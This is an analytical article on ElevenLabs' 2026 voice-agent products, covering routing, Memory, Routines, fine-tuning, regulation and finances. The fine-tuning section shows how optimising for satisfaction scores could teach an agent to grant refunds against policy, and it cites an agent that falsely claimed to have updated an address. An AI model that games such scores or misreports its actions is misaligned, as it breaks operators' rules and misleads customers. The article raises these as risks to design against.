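A router could make unavoidable waits less awkward by having the agent say "Let me look at that charge" as soon as it chooses the slow model. The soft timeout in ElevenAgents reacts only once the model is already slow. ElevenLabs recently raised the number of additional filler phrases customers can supply from 7 to 30, and added an option for a short pause between the phrase and the reply.

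Eleven Realtime Max may already do something similar, since it reasons before it answers but still starts speaking quickly. The changelog mentions a "Realtime Max opener" that had been reading tool calls aloud. This suggests Max produces an opening phrase separately from the main answer, although ElevenLabs doesn't explain the term.

The router's decision also takes time. If it takes 100 ms and starts only after the caller's turn has ended, every reply comes 100 ms later. The router can avoid this delay by working from the partial transcript during the end-of-turn wait, but then it may classify an incomplete question. For example, "Has my order shipped yet" seems to need only a lookup until the caller adds "because you've charged me for it twice".

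With speculative generation, the cheap model might already be answering the first half of the question when the caller mentions the double charge. The system would then discard that reply and send the complete question to the frontier model. Discarding a cheap reply wastes little money, so an engine that controlled both timing and routing could start the cheap model early and hold back the frontier model until the caller had finished. This would be a good reason to combine timing and routing, but ElevenLabs hasn't said Interaction Engine works this way.

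Escalation is harder to use in a voice call, because the agent can't safely start speaking until the scorer has approved the answer. Suppose the cheap model takes 400 ms to finish a short reply after its first token, and scoring takes another 150 ms. Even an easy turn would then take 1,475 ms instead of 925 ms. A turn that needed the frontier model would take 2,875 ms. The agent could begin speaking before the score arrived, but the caller might then hear it take back its answer.

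In a faster version, the cheap model decides at the start whether to answer or hand over, which it could do with the "update state" tool. The system then doesn't have to wait for a complete answer that it will discard. But the cheap model has to predict which questions it can't answer correctly, and it may get some wrong that it classifies as easy.

### When the model changes during a call

Two models with the same instructions can still differ in how they write and how they interpret the business's rules. Suppose that on turn six the cheap model tells a caller that waiving a late fee "shouldn't be a problem". On turn seven, the frontier model receives the conversation history, including that sentence, along with a company policy against waiving the fee. It can either honor a promise that nobody at the company authorized or contradict it. If it contradicts the promise, the caller, who doesn't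 know that the model has changed, hears one agent changing its mind.

The speech model can keep the voice the same, but a sudden change from short, casual replies to long, formal ones would still be noticeable. According to its changelog, ElevenLabs has already fixed a problem where agents could repeat a reply or run words together when a backup language model took over in the middle of a turn. The company also changed the backup order for one speech model so that a failure would no longer alter the agent's voice during a call. Backup models take over only when something fails, whereas a router could change models several times in every call.

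Each model also has its own software problems. In November, ElevenLabs fixed an error that ended conversations when Claude 5.5 models mixed reasoning with text or tool calls. A conversation can also lose the cache discount when it moves to a new workflow stage, even if the model stays the same, because the instructions may change.

Privacy rules apply to every model that processes the conversation. A business using Zero Retention Mode, for example, couldn't let the router choose a cheap model whose supplier stored the calls. Interaction Engine would need to exclude models that break these rules before comparing the rest on price or quality. The list of models approved for Zero Retention Mode has grown and now includes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the United States.

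The available models also change frequently. GPT-4.1 mini, which powered the best-scoring agent in VAmoS Bench, will shut down on 14 January 2027. ElevenLabs plans to send 10% of that model's requests to GPT-6 Luna from 15 December and all of them from 9 January. A router tuned to the weaknesses of GPT-4.1 mini might send the wrong questions to its replacement. RouteLLM's routers kept working with a different pair of models without retraining, but a business would still need to check this on its own calls.

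### How a developer could test the router

To test the router fairly, the developer could run the same simulated calls in four ways: entirely on the cheap model, entirely on the frontier model, with the router, and with a random choice that uses the frontier model for the same share of turns as the router does. If random choice does as well as the router, the router isn't identifying the hard questions. If the cheap model does as well as the frontier model, the business doesn't need a router.

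Average response time can hide slow turns. With the delays assumed above, a call with 14 fast turns and six slow ones averages 1,270 ms, even though each slow turn has a pause of more than two seconds. The developer should look at the slowest turns separately and listen to them with any filler speech included.

After launch, the developer can split real calls between two versions of the agent. ElevenLabs already offers such experiments, which compare response times and other results and give a 95% interval for the difference. It also records each conversation's cost in dollars. But small drops in quality take many calls to detect. If the original agent handles 63% of calls correctly, about the average in VAmoS Bench, the developer would need roughly 1,500 calls on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 58%.

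To investigate a bad call, the developer would need a record of each routing decision that shows the model, the reason or score for choosing it, the router's version, the tokens read from the cache, and the time until the caller heard a reply. The record should also show when a backup model took over, since ElevenLabs' *LLM cascading* warns that the default backup order may change without notice. ElevenLabs hasn't said which of these details Interaction Engine will provide.

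The developer could then take a sample of turns that the cheap model handled, rerun them on the frontier model without contacting the caller, and ask reviewers to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would reveal hard questions that the router had misclassified as easy. The replay would need simulated tools, so that rerunning a refund request didn't issue a second refund.

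Tasks where mistakes are rare but serious need a fixed rule for which model to use. A business might require a model it has tested to handle every refund, payment and identity check, even when the router rates the turn as easy. Workflows already allow this, but ElevenLabs hasn't said whether the model set in a workflow would override the one Interaction Engine selects, or whether customers could turn routing off for part of a call.

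## 11 November 2026: memory, automated tasks and custom models

Interaction Engine would work within a single conversation, while three other products from the Summit concern what happens between conversations. Memory carries details from one call to the next, Routines automates tasks around a call, and fine-tuning would use past calls to change the models. Murphy describes all three in the future tense, and ElevenLabs' release notes at the start of December don't list Memory or Routines among the new features.

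| Product | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recalls details from a customer's earlier conversations | Announced |
| Routines | Runs tasks before, during and after conversations | Announced |
| Fine-tuning for businesses | Adapts open-source language models and ElevenLabs voice models | Planned for "the coming months" |
| Scribe v3 Medical | Transcribes medical speech | Live version available in ElevenAgents |
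| ElevenAI | Takes meeting notes and dictation | Preview, by sign-up |
| Partner Program | Recruits firms that sell and install ElevenLabs' products | Open to applicants |
| Marketplace | Part of the company's plans for business customers and partners | Announced |

### Memory

Murphy's example is a phone subscriber who mentions in March that he is moving house. The phone company's customer relationship management system (CRM), which stores names, addresses and orders, has his current address but perhaps no field for a future move. Unless someone types a note and the next person reads it, the company forgets what he said.

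With Memory, the agent "distills the conversation into a structured record" after the call. For this caller, the record might hold the planned move, its date and the new address if he gave one, although ElevenLabs hasn't published the format. When he calls again in April, the system identifies him and retrieves the record. The agent asks whether he wants to transfer his service to the new address, and retires the old one.

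Speechify, a competitor, describes one way to build this in its documentation page *Memory*. When a call ends, a small language model reads the transcript and returns up to five short facts about the caller, each with a confidence score. The system stores the facts so it can search them by meaning, then adds the most relevant ones to the system prompt on the next call. Adding only those keeps the prompt short, because fifty facts of 20 tokens each would add as much to every request as the ten tools in the earlier example.

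ElevenLabs' customers can already add memory themselves. *ElevenLabs*, a guide from the database company SurrealDB, shows how to connect an agent to outside storage. The agent uses a tool to look up stored details during the call, and an automatic message delivers the transcript afterwards. The customer has to write and run a small web service between the two systems. Built-in memory would save customers this work, but Twilio already sells a similar product that recognizes returning customers across channels.

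According to Murphy, the CRM remains the primary record, and Memory holds details that "never had a field", such as preferences, constraints and upcoming occasions. A customer who prefers Spanish and can talk only after 5 pm is a simple case. The house move is harder because the billing department will look for the new address in the CRM. If Memory retires the old address but the CRM update fails, the agent could tell the subscriber that his service has moved when it hasn't. Murphy doesn't explain how the two records would stay consistent.

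Memory works only for a "returning authenticated customer", but Murphy doesn't say how customers prove who they are. A phone number is convenient, but families share phones and fraudsters can fake caller ID. A website login or a one-time code is more secure. Voice recognition would be an odd choice because ElevenLabs sells voice cloning, which could imitate the caller. ElevenLabs also has a product that analyzes live audio to classify callers as human or AI-generated, according to Sacra, which researches private companies.

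Identity checks were the most common obstacle in the failed τ-Voice calls, and Memory makes mistakes in them more harmful. A fraudster who passes the check could learn that the subscriber is about to move and use that to intercept a new phone or bank card. An agent should therefore not retrieve the record, or use anything from it in a greeting, until the check is complete.

The record can also be wrong. Suppose the subscriber had said his mother was moving, and the model recorded the move as his. If the agent asks about it in April, he can correct the mistake. If it acts without asking, he could lose his phone service. Fini's *AI agent memory*, a guide from a company that sells customer support agents, warns that memory "makes mistakes durable", since the agent will confidently repeat a wrong fact for months unless someone has a way to remove it. Fini suggests tracking how often the system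 correctly matches returning customers and how often agents ask for information those customers have already given. A business would also want to check a sample of remembered facts against the original calls, because neither measure would catch an error the customer never mentions.

### Routines

Much of the work in customer support starts after the caller hangs up. Murphy describes Routines as an automation layer that can email a report, write to a CRM or start a call. One example is a mortgage lender that screens an applicant and calls back within minutes.

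Murphy doesn't list the steps, but the job would probably go roughly like this. An applicant submits a form on the lender's website, which triggers the Routine. The Routine looks for an existing record in the CRM, checks the form for missing information, compares the loan amount and income with the lender's basic criteria, and confirms that the applicant agreed to a call. It then has the agent phone the applicant.

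During the call, the agent verifies the applicant's identity and asks for missing information, such as how long they have been in their current job. The Routine could save each answer as it arrives and look for a free appointment with a loan officer. Afterwards, it would write a summary to the CRM, email the applicant a list of documents to bring, and create a task for the officer. If nobody answered, it could schedule another call.

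ElevenAgents can already place calls, run tools in the background and send data to other software when a call ends. In October ElevenLabs added tools for changing and deleting Google Calendar events, along with rules for hanging up on answering machines, according to Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's updates. Routines would let a business connect these features in one place instead of writing its own software or paying for another automation service.

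Long chains of steps fail more often than short ones. If each of eight steps works 98% of the time, the whole job finishes without a problem only 85% of the time. The lender needs to know where a failed job stopped and whether it is safe to restart it.

From 26 November, ElevenLabs' servers may return a timeout error when they are slow, and the company suggests that developers retry the request. If the server had already started phoning the applicant before it returned the error, retrying could produce a second call. Developers usually prevent this by giving each job a unique number, so that the server can detect and ignore repeats. In November, ElevenLabs fixed a related fault that made agents reply twice when WhatsApp redelivered a message.

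Murphy's other example, a clinic that offers a canceled appointment to patients on a waiting list, has a similar problem. If the Routine phones three patients at once, two may accept the same slot. The clinic would have to call them one at a time or reserve the slot while each patient decides.

It isn't clear how much of a Routine would follow fixed rules and how much would be left to a language model. The lender could safely use a model to summarize the call, but using one to decide which applicants deserve a callback would be automating a judgment about credit.

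### Fine-tuning on a business's own calls

Fine-tuning changes a model by continuing its training on a narrower set of examples, whereas memory changes only the model's input. ElevenLabs plans to help businesses fine-tune certain open-source language models and ElevenLabs' own voice models. A business would supply data from its live agents and choose a target, such as reliability or a customer satisfaction score (CSAT), and ElevenLabs' researchers would help with the training.

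Staniszewski compares the service to each company having its own reinforcement-learning stack. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. A simpler method is to train the model on transcripts of good calls. Murphy doesn't specify which method ElevenLabs would use for which models.

ElevenLabs already has experience with the voice half of this plan. Since 2 November, every customer has been able to fine-tune a professional voice clone, a copy of one person's voice, on Eleven v4. The goal of that training is to make the clone sound like the person's recordings. Training a voice to raise satisfaction scores is harder, because callers respond to the whole conversation, not just the voice.

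CSAT usually comes from a survey at the end of a call. If one caller in ten responds, 10,000 calls produce 1,000 scores. In a call with 20 agent replies, one score covers all 20, so the trainers can't tell which reply pleased or annoyed the caller. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. To get more data, the trainers could build a second model that predicts a score from the transcript, but the agent would then learn to raise the predicted score, even where the prediction is wrong.

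The target can also reward the wrong behavior. Suppose 100 callers want a refund and 70 are entitled to one. Suppose also that callers who get a refund give an average score of 4.5 out of 5, and those who don't give 2.5. An agent that follows the rules would average 3.9, while one that refunds everyone would average 4.5. Training on the score alone would teach the agent to break the company's rules, and callers who tried to talk their way around those rules would help to train it.

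False reassurance can also earn a good survey score, at least until the customer finds out. The τ-Voice agent that falsely claimed to have updated an address might have scored well if the survey had followed immediately. A business could reduce this risk by also checking whether the agent made the right changes in its systems and counting customers who call again about the same problem within a week. Refund limits should stay in the workflow, outside the model, where training can't weaken them.

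Murphy adds that businesses will be able to "continuously optimize based on each new interaction". Every update produces a slightly different model, so last month's test results no longer apply to the agent taking calls. A careful business would update in batches and keep a set of test calls out of the training data.

A small model fine-tuned on one company's calls might handle its routine questions as well as a much larger general model, which would make it a natural choice for the cheaper option in model routing. Its supplier also can't withdraw it the way GPT-4.1 mini will be withdrawn in January, although the business would still need ElevenLabs or someone else to host it.

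### Scribe v3 Medical

ElevenLabs presents Scribe v3 Medical, a transcription model for healthcare, as an early example of this specialization. Murphy writes that it recognizes thousands of medical terms and can distinguish cycloserine, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, from cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. A similar model for financial services is in development.

The live version, Scribe v3 Live Medical, is available to every ElevenAgents customer, including those who keep their data in the European Union. It works only with the third version of ElevenLabs' turn-taking model. US customers subject to HIPAA must sign an agreement with ElevenLabs before sending patients' health information.

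Murphy claims "much greater accuracy" but gives no error rate for medical speech. ElevenLabs reports that its general model, Scribe v3, makes 27% fewer word errors than Scribe v2 on FLEURS, a multilingual speech benchmark. That result is weak evidence of accuracy on drug names, because an ordinary error count weights a wrong drug name the same as a wrong "the".

A cheaper alternative for some businesses is to give Scribe v3 Live a list of up to 10,000 terms to listen for. A clinic could supply its own drug names, but cycloserine and cyclosporine would both be on the list, and the model would still have to distinguish them by sound and context. For a prescription, the agent should read the name back or confirm it against the patient's record.

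### ElevenAI, partners and the Marketplace

ElevenAI is for employees' own conversations. *What ElevenLabs' ElevenAI app means for your meetings* (Owen, 2026), which retells a TechCrunch report of 13 November, describes it as an experimental team app that combines meeting notes, dictation in more than 90 languages, and follow-up work such as drafting emails. Early access requires signing up and, according to Sacra, is free. Sacra also says that participants are notified of the recording and consent to it.

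The app uses the same speech technology as ElevenAgents, but no automated agent talks with callers. Transcription can take longer because nobody is waiting for a reply. The app takes ElevenLabs into office software, where customers already have notetakers and may see little reason to switch.

The Partner Program is for companies that bring ElevenLabs' products to other businesses. ElevenLabs offers them referral fees, and they can also earn money by consulting and by installing and managing agents. The program includes a training academy with certification and a public directory of partners. Its endorsers include the consulting firms Deloitte and Slalom.

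ElevenLabs' earlier *Commercial Partner Program* was for consultancies, system integrators and people who referred customers. The new program is also open to technology companies, cloud providers and private equity firms, which can encourage the companies they own to adopt ElevenLabs. Consultants could be especially useful for connecting agents to old phone and customer systems, the work that Staniszewski had said usually took the most time.

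Murphy groups the ElevenLabs Marketplace with the Partner Program as part of the company's "enterprise ecosystem". This marketplace is separate from the older Iconic Marketplace, which licenses the voices of Michael Caine, Matthew McConaughey and others. Businesses can buy ElevenLabs' products through cloud providers' marketplaces with money they have already committed to those providers.

### Disclosure and marking in the European Union

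Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains two duties that matter for voice agents. The first requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people are told, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A business that launches an agent under its own name may count as the provider and should not assume that ElevenLabs will handle the disclosure.

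The second duty is to mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. United Nations University quotes the law as covering "synthetic audio, image, video or text content", so the duty applies to an agent's chat replies as well as its voice.

The EU's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Resemble AI, which sells voice and watermarking technology. *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer* (Dina, 2026) reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Some accounts, including Resemble AI's, misleadingly say that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU technology law, postponed only the rules for high-risk systems. The December deadline has now passed. ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 and Eleven Realtime after 2 August, so regulators might regard them as new systems that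 never had a grace period.

Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the official guidance, says a provider may use one marking technique or several, as long as the result is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. A voluntary code of practice sets more detailed and stricter measures, which call for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

ElevenLabs embeds inaudible watermarks in the audio it generates. On 17 November it released a test version of a tool that checks an uploaded audio file for the watermark. If the tool can identify the recording, it returns the product, the model and the time of generation, but never the prompt or the customer's account.

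Phone calls are a difficult case because a live call has no file to carry signed metadata, which leaves only the watermark, and telephone networks compress sound. Resemble AI advises companies to test watermarks after compression and re-encoding. ElevenLabs' release note gives no detection rate for phone recordings.

Callers can't hear a watermark, so the business still has to tell them that they are talking to an AI system. A workflow stage that speaks an exact text, with interruptions turned off, could do this. ElevenLabs' separate product for automated receptionists has a setting that opens the call with a recording notice in a second voice, but that notice covers the separate duty to tell callers they are being recorded and doesn't disclose the AI.

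### Automated calls in the United States

In the US, businesses using Routines would be subject to the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A business generally needs a person's consent before an AI agent calls their mobile phone, and the FCC's rules require written consent for marketing calls. The agent must also identify the business. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the law, so some of the details may change.

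The mortgage applicant who gives a number and asks for a call has probably consented to a call about the application. If the agent uses the call to sell insurance, the lender may also need written consent for that. A clinic's appointment reminders face looser rules than marketing, but an offer of a new cosmetic treatment would be harder to defend as a reminder.

People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. A Routine that called 1,000 people from the wrong list could lead to at least $500,000 in damages. The consent check should be a fixed rule that runs before the call and stops the Routine if no valid consent is on file.

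If a customer tells the agent, "Don't call me again," a language model might store that in memory as a preference, like a preference for Spanish, and the Routine that places calls may never read it. A request to stop calls has to reach the business's official do-not-call list immediately.

### Personal data and Zero Retention Mode

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to remembered details like any other personal data. A business needs a legal basis for keeping them, must tell customers what it collects, and may keep only what it needs, for only as long as it needs it. Customers can ask to see the data, correct it or, in many cases, have it deleted.

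These rules are awkward for a system designed to collect whatever might be useful later. A phone company can reasonably store the fact that a customer is planning to move until the move is over. But a customer might explain that he can talk only after 5 pm because he has dialysis in the afternoons. The company needs the time but has no reason to store the treatment, which is health data and has stronger protection. An extraction model would have to save only the time.

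Speechify's *Voice agent memory* advertises deletion by caller for GDPR requests. Murphy's description of Memory doesn't mention how a customer could inspect, correct or delete a record. Deletion would also have to cover any details a Routine had copied to the CRM or an email, and any use of the same call as training data for fine-tuning. The call's influence on a trained model is harder to remove than a transcript in a database.

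The GDPR also limits decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect people. A Routine that rejects mortgage applicants without human involvement could breach this rule, though one that only collects missing information for a loan officer is unlikely to.

ElevenLabs documents several ways to reduce what it stores. Since February 2026, customers have been able to remove chosen types of information, such as names and email addresses, from transcripts, audio and analysis before storage, according to ElevenLabs (2026). In November the company extended this to each message in channels such as email and WhatsApp. If Memory builds its record from the redacted version, a business that removes addresses would also lose the subscriber's new address from Memory. If Memory uses the original, it would keep the address even though the business had asked ElevenLabs to remove it from the transcript.

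Enterprise customers can use Zero Retention Mode, in which ElevenLabs stores nothing after a call. The mode is incompatible with Memory, which has to keep a record for the next call. Murphy doesn't address this conflict when describing Memory.

ElevenLabs has resolved similar conflicts by switching features off. It does not translate transcripts of zero-retention conversations, and it no longer groups problems from zero-retention customers' agents into common issues. If a call moves to an agent in Zero Retention Mode, the mode covers the rest of the conversation, at least for calls over one common type of internet connection. Fine-tuning has the same problem, since ElevenLabs would have no stored calls to train on.

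A customer could get around this by storing the memory in its own system. During the call, the agent would use one tool to look up the subscriber's details in the phone company's database and another to save the planned move there. ElevenLabs would retain nothing, and the phone company would decide what to keep and when to delete it. But the phone company would have to build the kind of system that Memory is supposed to replace. Hospitals and banks are among the customers most likely to need Zero Retention Mode, and Murphy's examples, patient reminders and mortgage callbacks, are for those industries.

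## September to December 2026: the business of being the interaction layer

Enterprise customers already provided most of ElevenLabs' revenue before it announced these products. On 2 September 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) reported that they accounted for 55% of its revenue and that its agents handled over 15 million conversations a week, up from roughly 850,000 a week in the first nine months of 2025 (about 33 million in total). At the end of September, ElevenLabs (2026) reported that weekly conversations had tripled since February and that annual recurring revenue (ARR) from ElevenAgents had more than tripled.

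ARR is a company's current recurring revenue projected over a full year. A fast-growing company's ARR is well above what it earned in the past twelve months. Revenue from calls billed by the minute recurs only if customers keep making calls.

### How much of the revenue comes from agents

Staniszewski described ElevenLabs' early revenue growth on stage in Paris in July, according to *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026). After the company released its first speech model in early 2023, ARR took about 20 months to reach $100 million, another ten to reach $200 million and five more to reach $300 million by the end of 2025.

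Reports of year-end ARR differ slightly. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund in talks to invest in ElevenLabs*, puts it at more than $330 million. The Chinese technology reporter 乐天 (2026), in *语音AI公司ElevenLabs完成3亿美元员工股份回购 估值220亿美元*, puts it at $350 million and adds that ARR passed $500 million in the first four months of 2026.

Sources differ on when ElevenLabs' ARR reached about $600 million. Interviewing Staniszewski in Paris, Jason Calacanis put it near that figure, and Staniszewski didn't dispute it. But Stanciuc (2026) writes in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* that the company reported $600 million in September. Calacanis probably rounded up, though growth may have stalled over the summer. On 25 November, Bloomberg reported $700 million, citing one unnamed person, and ElevenLabs declined to comment.

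If these figures are right, ARR doubled in eleven months, but growth slowed after April. ARR rose by about $150 million from January to April, or nearly $40 million a month, and by about $200 million over the next seven months, or just under $30 million a month.

None of these figures gives the share of revenue that comes from agents. The 55% doesn't either, because large companies also buy narration, dubbing and transcription, and small businesses buy agents. But the growth rates do put an upper limit on that share. If total ARR rose from $350 million to $600 million between February and September, and ElevenLabs' other products didn't shrink, agents added at most $250 million. If agent ARR tripled over the same period, two-thirds of it was new, so it was at most $375 million in September, or 63% of the total.

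There is no useful lower limit, since growth from $10 million to $30 million would also count as tripling. Call volume gives a rough idea of the size. Fifteen million conversations a week is 780 million a year. If they lasted two minutes on average and cost $0.10 a minute, the 2024 launch price, they would bring in $156 million, about a quarter of ARR. The two-minute average is a guess, and large customers probably negotiate discounts.

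ElevenLabs' move to agents shows in its revenue. Agent revenue tripled while total ARR rose about 1.7 times, so agents' share of ARR must have grown by around three-quarters, as it would in a rise from 15% to 26%.

ElevenLabs pays for the language models in many of its customers' calls. If it bills customers for those models and counts that money as revenue, part of its revenue growth goes to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rather than to profit. Interaction Engine could then reduce ElevenLabs' reported revenue by sending easy turns to cheaper models, even if it made each call more profitable.

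### What investors are paying for

| Date | Valuation | ARR around that time | Valuation divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $3.3 billion | Over $100 million | Below 33 |
| February 2026 | $11 billion | $330 to $350 million | 31 to 33 |
| September 2026 | $22 billion | $600 million | 37 |
| November 2026 (early talks) | $33 billion | $700 million | 47 |

Sequoia led the February round, in which ElevenLabs raised $500 million. In September, employees sold $300 million of their own shares to investors, so the company received none of that money. The sale valued ElevenLabs at $22 billion, a price that *ElevenLabs in talks for tender offer at $22bn valuation, doubling February mark* (Stan, 2026) had reported months earlier, on 3 July. The next round would start in early 2027, although some investors want it sooner.

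Investors would therefore pay more for each dollar of ARR than they did in February, even though ARR is growing more slowly. If ARR keeps rising by $30 million a month, it will reach about $820 million by the end of March, and $33 billion would still be 40 times that. Investors may expect agents to outgrow the rest of the company. They may also have become more interested in AI companies after Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised $107.3 billion.

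Stanciuc calls the price steep compared with ElevenLabs' peers. It is steep compared with Synthesia, an AI video company valued in January at $4 billion, or 29 times its yearly revenue of about $140 million. The comparison with the French AI company Mistral is less clear. Investors valued Mistral at €21 billion in September, over 50 times the $400 million in revenue it had passed early in the year, though its revenue had presumably grown by then.

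The valuations also look chosen to be multiples of 11, which ElevenLabs likes. Poland's state development bank bought a stake of exactly $11 million in June. Valuations limited to numbers like 22 or 33 can't follow the company's results very closely.

ElevenLabs could go public within two and a half years, according to *‘Let our people share in some of the value’* (Dina, 2026). In September it appointed Ethan Tandowsky as chief financial officer. He came from the payments company Adyen, where he had joined the finance team two years before its listing. As a public company, ElevenLabs might have to break down its revenue in more detail.

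### The case for the strategy

According to Murphy, Staniszewski predicted at the New York Summit that conversational agents would be "as essential as cloud or payments" for every business within a few years. ElevenLabs can profit from this only if customers care more about how an agent deals with people than about which language model it uses.

ElevenLabs argues that strong models are now easy to get. In June it extended this argument to agents, in the description of a session it ran at a Gartner conference for business technology buyers. The description, listed in Gartner's *AI Agents 2.0* (2026), begins "AI agents are becoming a commodity" and argues that companies adopt or reject agents because of the experience. ElevenLabs itself sells agents, so if they are becoming a commodity, its income depends on keeping a lead in voice, timing and reliability that customers will pay extra for.

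Language models aren't fully interchangeable yet either. A customer can plug GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 into the same agent, but the two models' scores differed widely in the τ-Voice text tests.

ElevenLabs' second argument is that manners vary from place to place. The voice, vocabulary and pace that suit a bank in Munich may not suit a restaurant in Osaka, so the company sends engineers and researchers to adapt agents to each organization. It made this argument most fully on 16 November, when it agreed to buy Kotoba, a Japanese voice AI company founded in 2023. ElevenLabs (2026) explains that Japanese speakers change their vocabulary to suit the listener, avoid saying "no" directly and often leave out the subject of a sentence, and that their pauses "signal thought rather than awkwardness".

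The last example is complicated by the ten-language study of turn-taking, in which Japanese speakers answered fastest. But that study covered yes/no questions, and ElevenLabs may have longer or more delicate answers in mind. An agent in Japan might need to wait while a caller thinks but answer simple questions immediately. Someone has to measure the right timing for each kind of exchange, which supports the argument for local research but not for relying on cultural generalizations.

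Much of this local knowledge also concerns what the agent says. In a pipeline, the language model determines whether the agent apologizes and how it avoids a blunt "no". ElevenLabs can influence these responses with instructions or fine-tuning, but it doesn't make the frontier models that generate many of them.

Kotoba has only 15 employees, according to the Taiwanese reporter 吳 (2026) in *語音AI巨頭ElevenLabs首度收購日企 買下Kotoba插旗亞洲*. ElevenLabs' purchase of the company still needed regulatory approval when ElevenLabs announced the deal. Kotoba's most valuable asset may be its customer Salesforce, the business software company whose investment arm has backed both Kotoba and ElevenLabs. Since August, Kotoba's speech model, Koto, has handled Japanese phone conversations in Salesforce's Agentforce Voice. The agent belongs to Salesforce, though, and Koto supplies the speech.

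ElevenLabs also relies on a local partner for its own agents in Japan. NTT Docomo Business X connects ElevenAgents to companies' existing phone systems, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Docomo Business X and ElevenLabs link voice AI to enterprise telephony*.

ElevenLabs also argues that it can improve its models and products together because it owns "the full stack". If agents mishear account numbers on calls, for example, its researchers can retrain the transcription model, and every customer gets the improvement. Emma Norchet of T. Rowe Price calls this combination "an important structural advantage", but the firm co-led the September share sale, so it has a stake in the claim.

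ElevenLabs' stack lacks its most expensive part, the frontier language model. In VAmoS Bench, ElevenLabs' platform did no better than an agent that combined ElevenLabs' voice with Deepgram's transcription, so the result is no evidence that buying everything from one company helps.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

OpenAI and Google provide language models for ElevenAgents and also sell their own voice systems, GPT-Live and Gemini Live. The risk predicted in 2025, that the labs would make ElevenLabs redundant, is now greater because ElevenLabs depends on them for more of what it sells. A lab could hurt ElevenLabs while still supplying it, by pricing its own voice system so low that customers pay less for a whole agent than ElevenLabs spends on the language model and its other costs.

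The labs also have a reason to cooperate. When a business picks a GPT model in ElevenAgents, OpenAI earns money from the call even though it lost the sale of the voice system. Google Cloud went further and co-hosted a dinner with ElevenLabs for technology executives in August. IDC's *Executive Dinner* (2026) advertises the event.

Amazon can compete in more areas because it sells cloud computing, a contact-center service called Amazon Connect and a speech-to-speech model called Nova Sonic. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by December 2025 Amazon was linking Connect and Nova Sonic. According to CX Today's *Letter from AWS re:Invent*, Amazon claims that the model has a delay under 200 ms, handles interruptions naturally and recognizes emotional tone. Those are close to ElevenLabs' selling points, although Nova Sonic failed to answer most interruptions in the 2025 test by Lin and colleagues.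 Pasquale DeMaio of Amazon Connect wanted customers to be able to set up the service and take a good call in under an hour. If that works for most businesses, fewer of them will need ElevenLabs' visiting engineers.

ElevenLabs' main reply is still that its customers can switch models if a supplier raises prices or withdraws a model. The planned fine-tuning service would add small models that no lab could take away. This protects ElevenLabs from any single supplier and should work well for routine requests. But Interaction Engine is supposed to send difficult requests to frontier models, which only a few companies make.

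Ashley Kramer, who previously led enterprise sales at ElevenLabs' competitor OpenAI, became ElevenLabs' first chief revenue officer in September. She runs global sales and oversees partnerships, including the programs for consultants and resellers. Her experience should help in long negotiations with large companies, where OpenAI will often be the other bidder, though it doesn't change what the two companies can offer.

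### What a customer would have to rebuild

Being able to switch language models doesn't make it easy to leave ElevenLabs. For example, the phone company whose subscriber is moving house runs its customer records and order system on its own computers, so another agent could use them. The company could also reuse its documents and written instructions with some editing. But it would have to recreate the workflow, adjust the new system's timing and repeat its tests. If it had adopted Memory, Routines and a fine-tuned voice, it would have to replace those too.

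The features that make ElevenLabs more than a supplier of voices therefore also make careful buyers more hesitant. ElevenLabs answers that it is neutral about language models and that it also sells its speech models separately, so a business can buy the voice and build or choose the rest. Buying only the voice makes the customer less dependent on ElevenLabs, but it returns ElevenLabs to its original business of supplying voices.

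A buyer could limit the risk by keeping copies of its instructions, test calls and customer memories outside the platform. It could also run a small set of calls on a second platform once a year. That would cost some money, but it would show how long a move would take before the buyer had to make one.

### Who owns which layer: IBM watsonx Orchestrate

In March 2026, IBM and ElevenLabs announced that they would add ElevenLabs' text-to-speech and speech-to-text to watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's software for building, coordinating and controlling a company's AI agents. IBM's *Enterprise AI Finds its Voice* (2026) mentions ElevenAgents only in the standard description of ElevenLabs at the end. IBM had made a similar deal with Deepgram a month earlier, according to *IBM integrates Deepgram voice AI into watsonx Orchestrate platform* (Pattanaik, 2026).

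As of July, IBM's customer instructions in *Managing voice configuration* listed ElevenLabs, Deepgram and IBM's own Watson for text-to-speech, but only Deepgram and Watson for speech-to-text. IBM provided the timing controls. Its *Configuring voice settings for agents* explains how customers set the length of silence that ends a caller's turn, the amount of speech that counts as an interruption, the hold music and the prompts for callers who go quiet.

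IBM's sample configuration ends the caller's turn after 0.8 seconds of silence, four times the typical gap between human speakers. The caller would then have to wait for the language model before hearing a reply in an ElevenLabs voice. The call would not use ElevenLabs' turn-taking model.

*Voice brings AI agent orchestration closer to customers* (Anthony, 2026) reports a December interview in which Kramer and Bruno Aziza, who works on data and AI strategy at IBM, described a different division of work. IBM would coordinate the client's agents, which Aziza said could come from ElevenLabs, Microsoft or Salesforce, and ElevenLabs would add the interaction. If the agent runs on ElevenAgents, ElevenLabs provides much more of the call. The last column below is an inference from their remarks.

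| Part of the call | Voice setup in IBM's documentation | ElevenAgents agent coordinated by IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies and access to systems | IBM and the client | IBM and the client |
| The agent's instructions and tools | IBM | ElevenLabs |
| Choice of language model | IBM | ElevenLabs |
| Turn-taking and interruptions | IBM | ElevenLabs |
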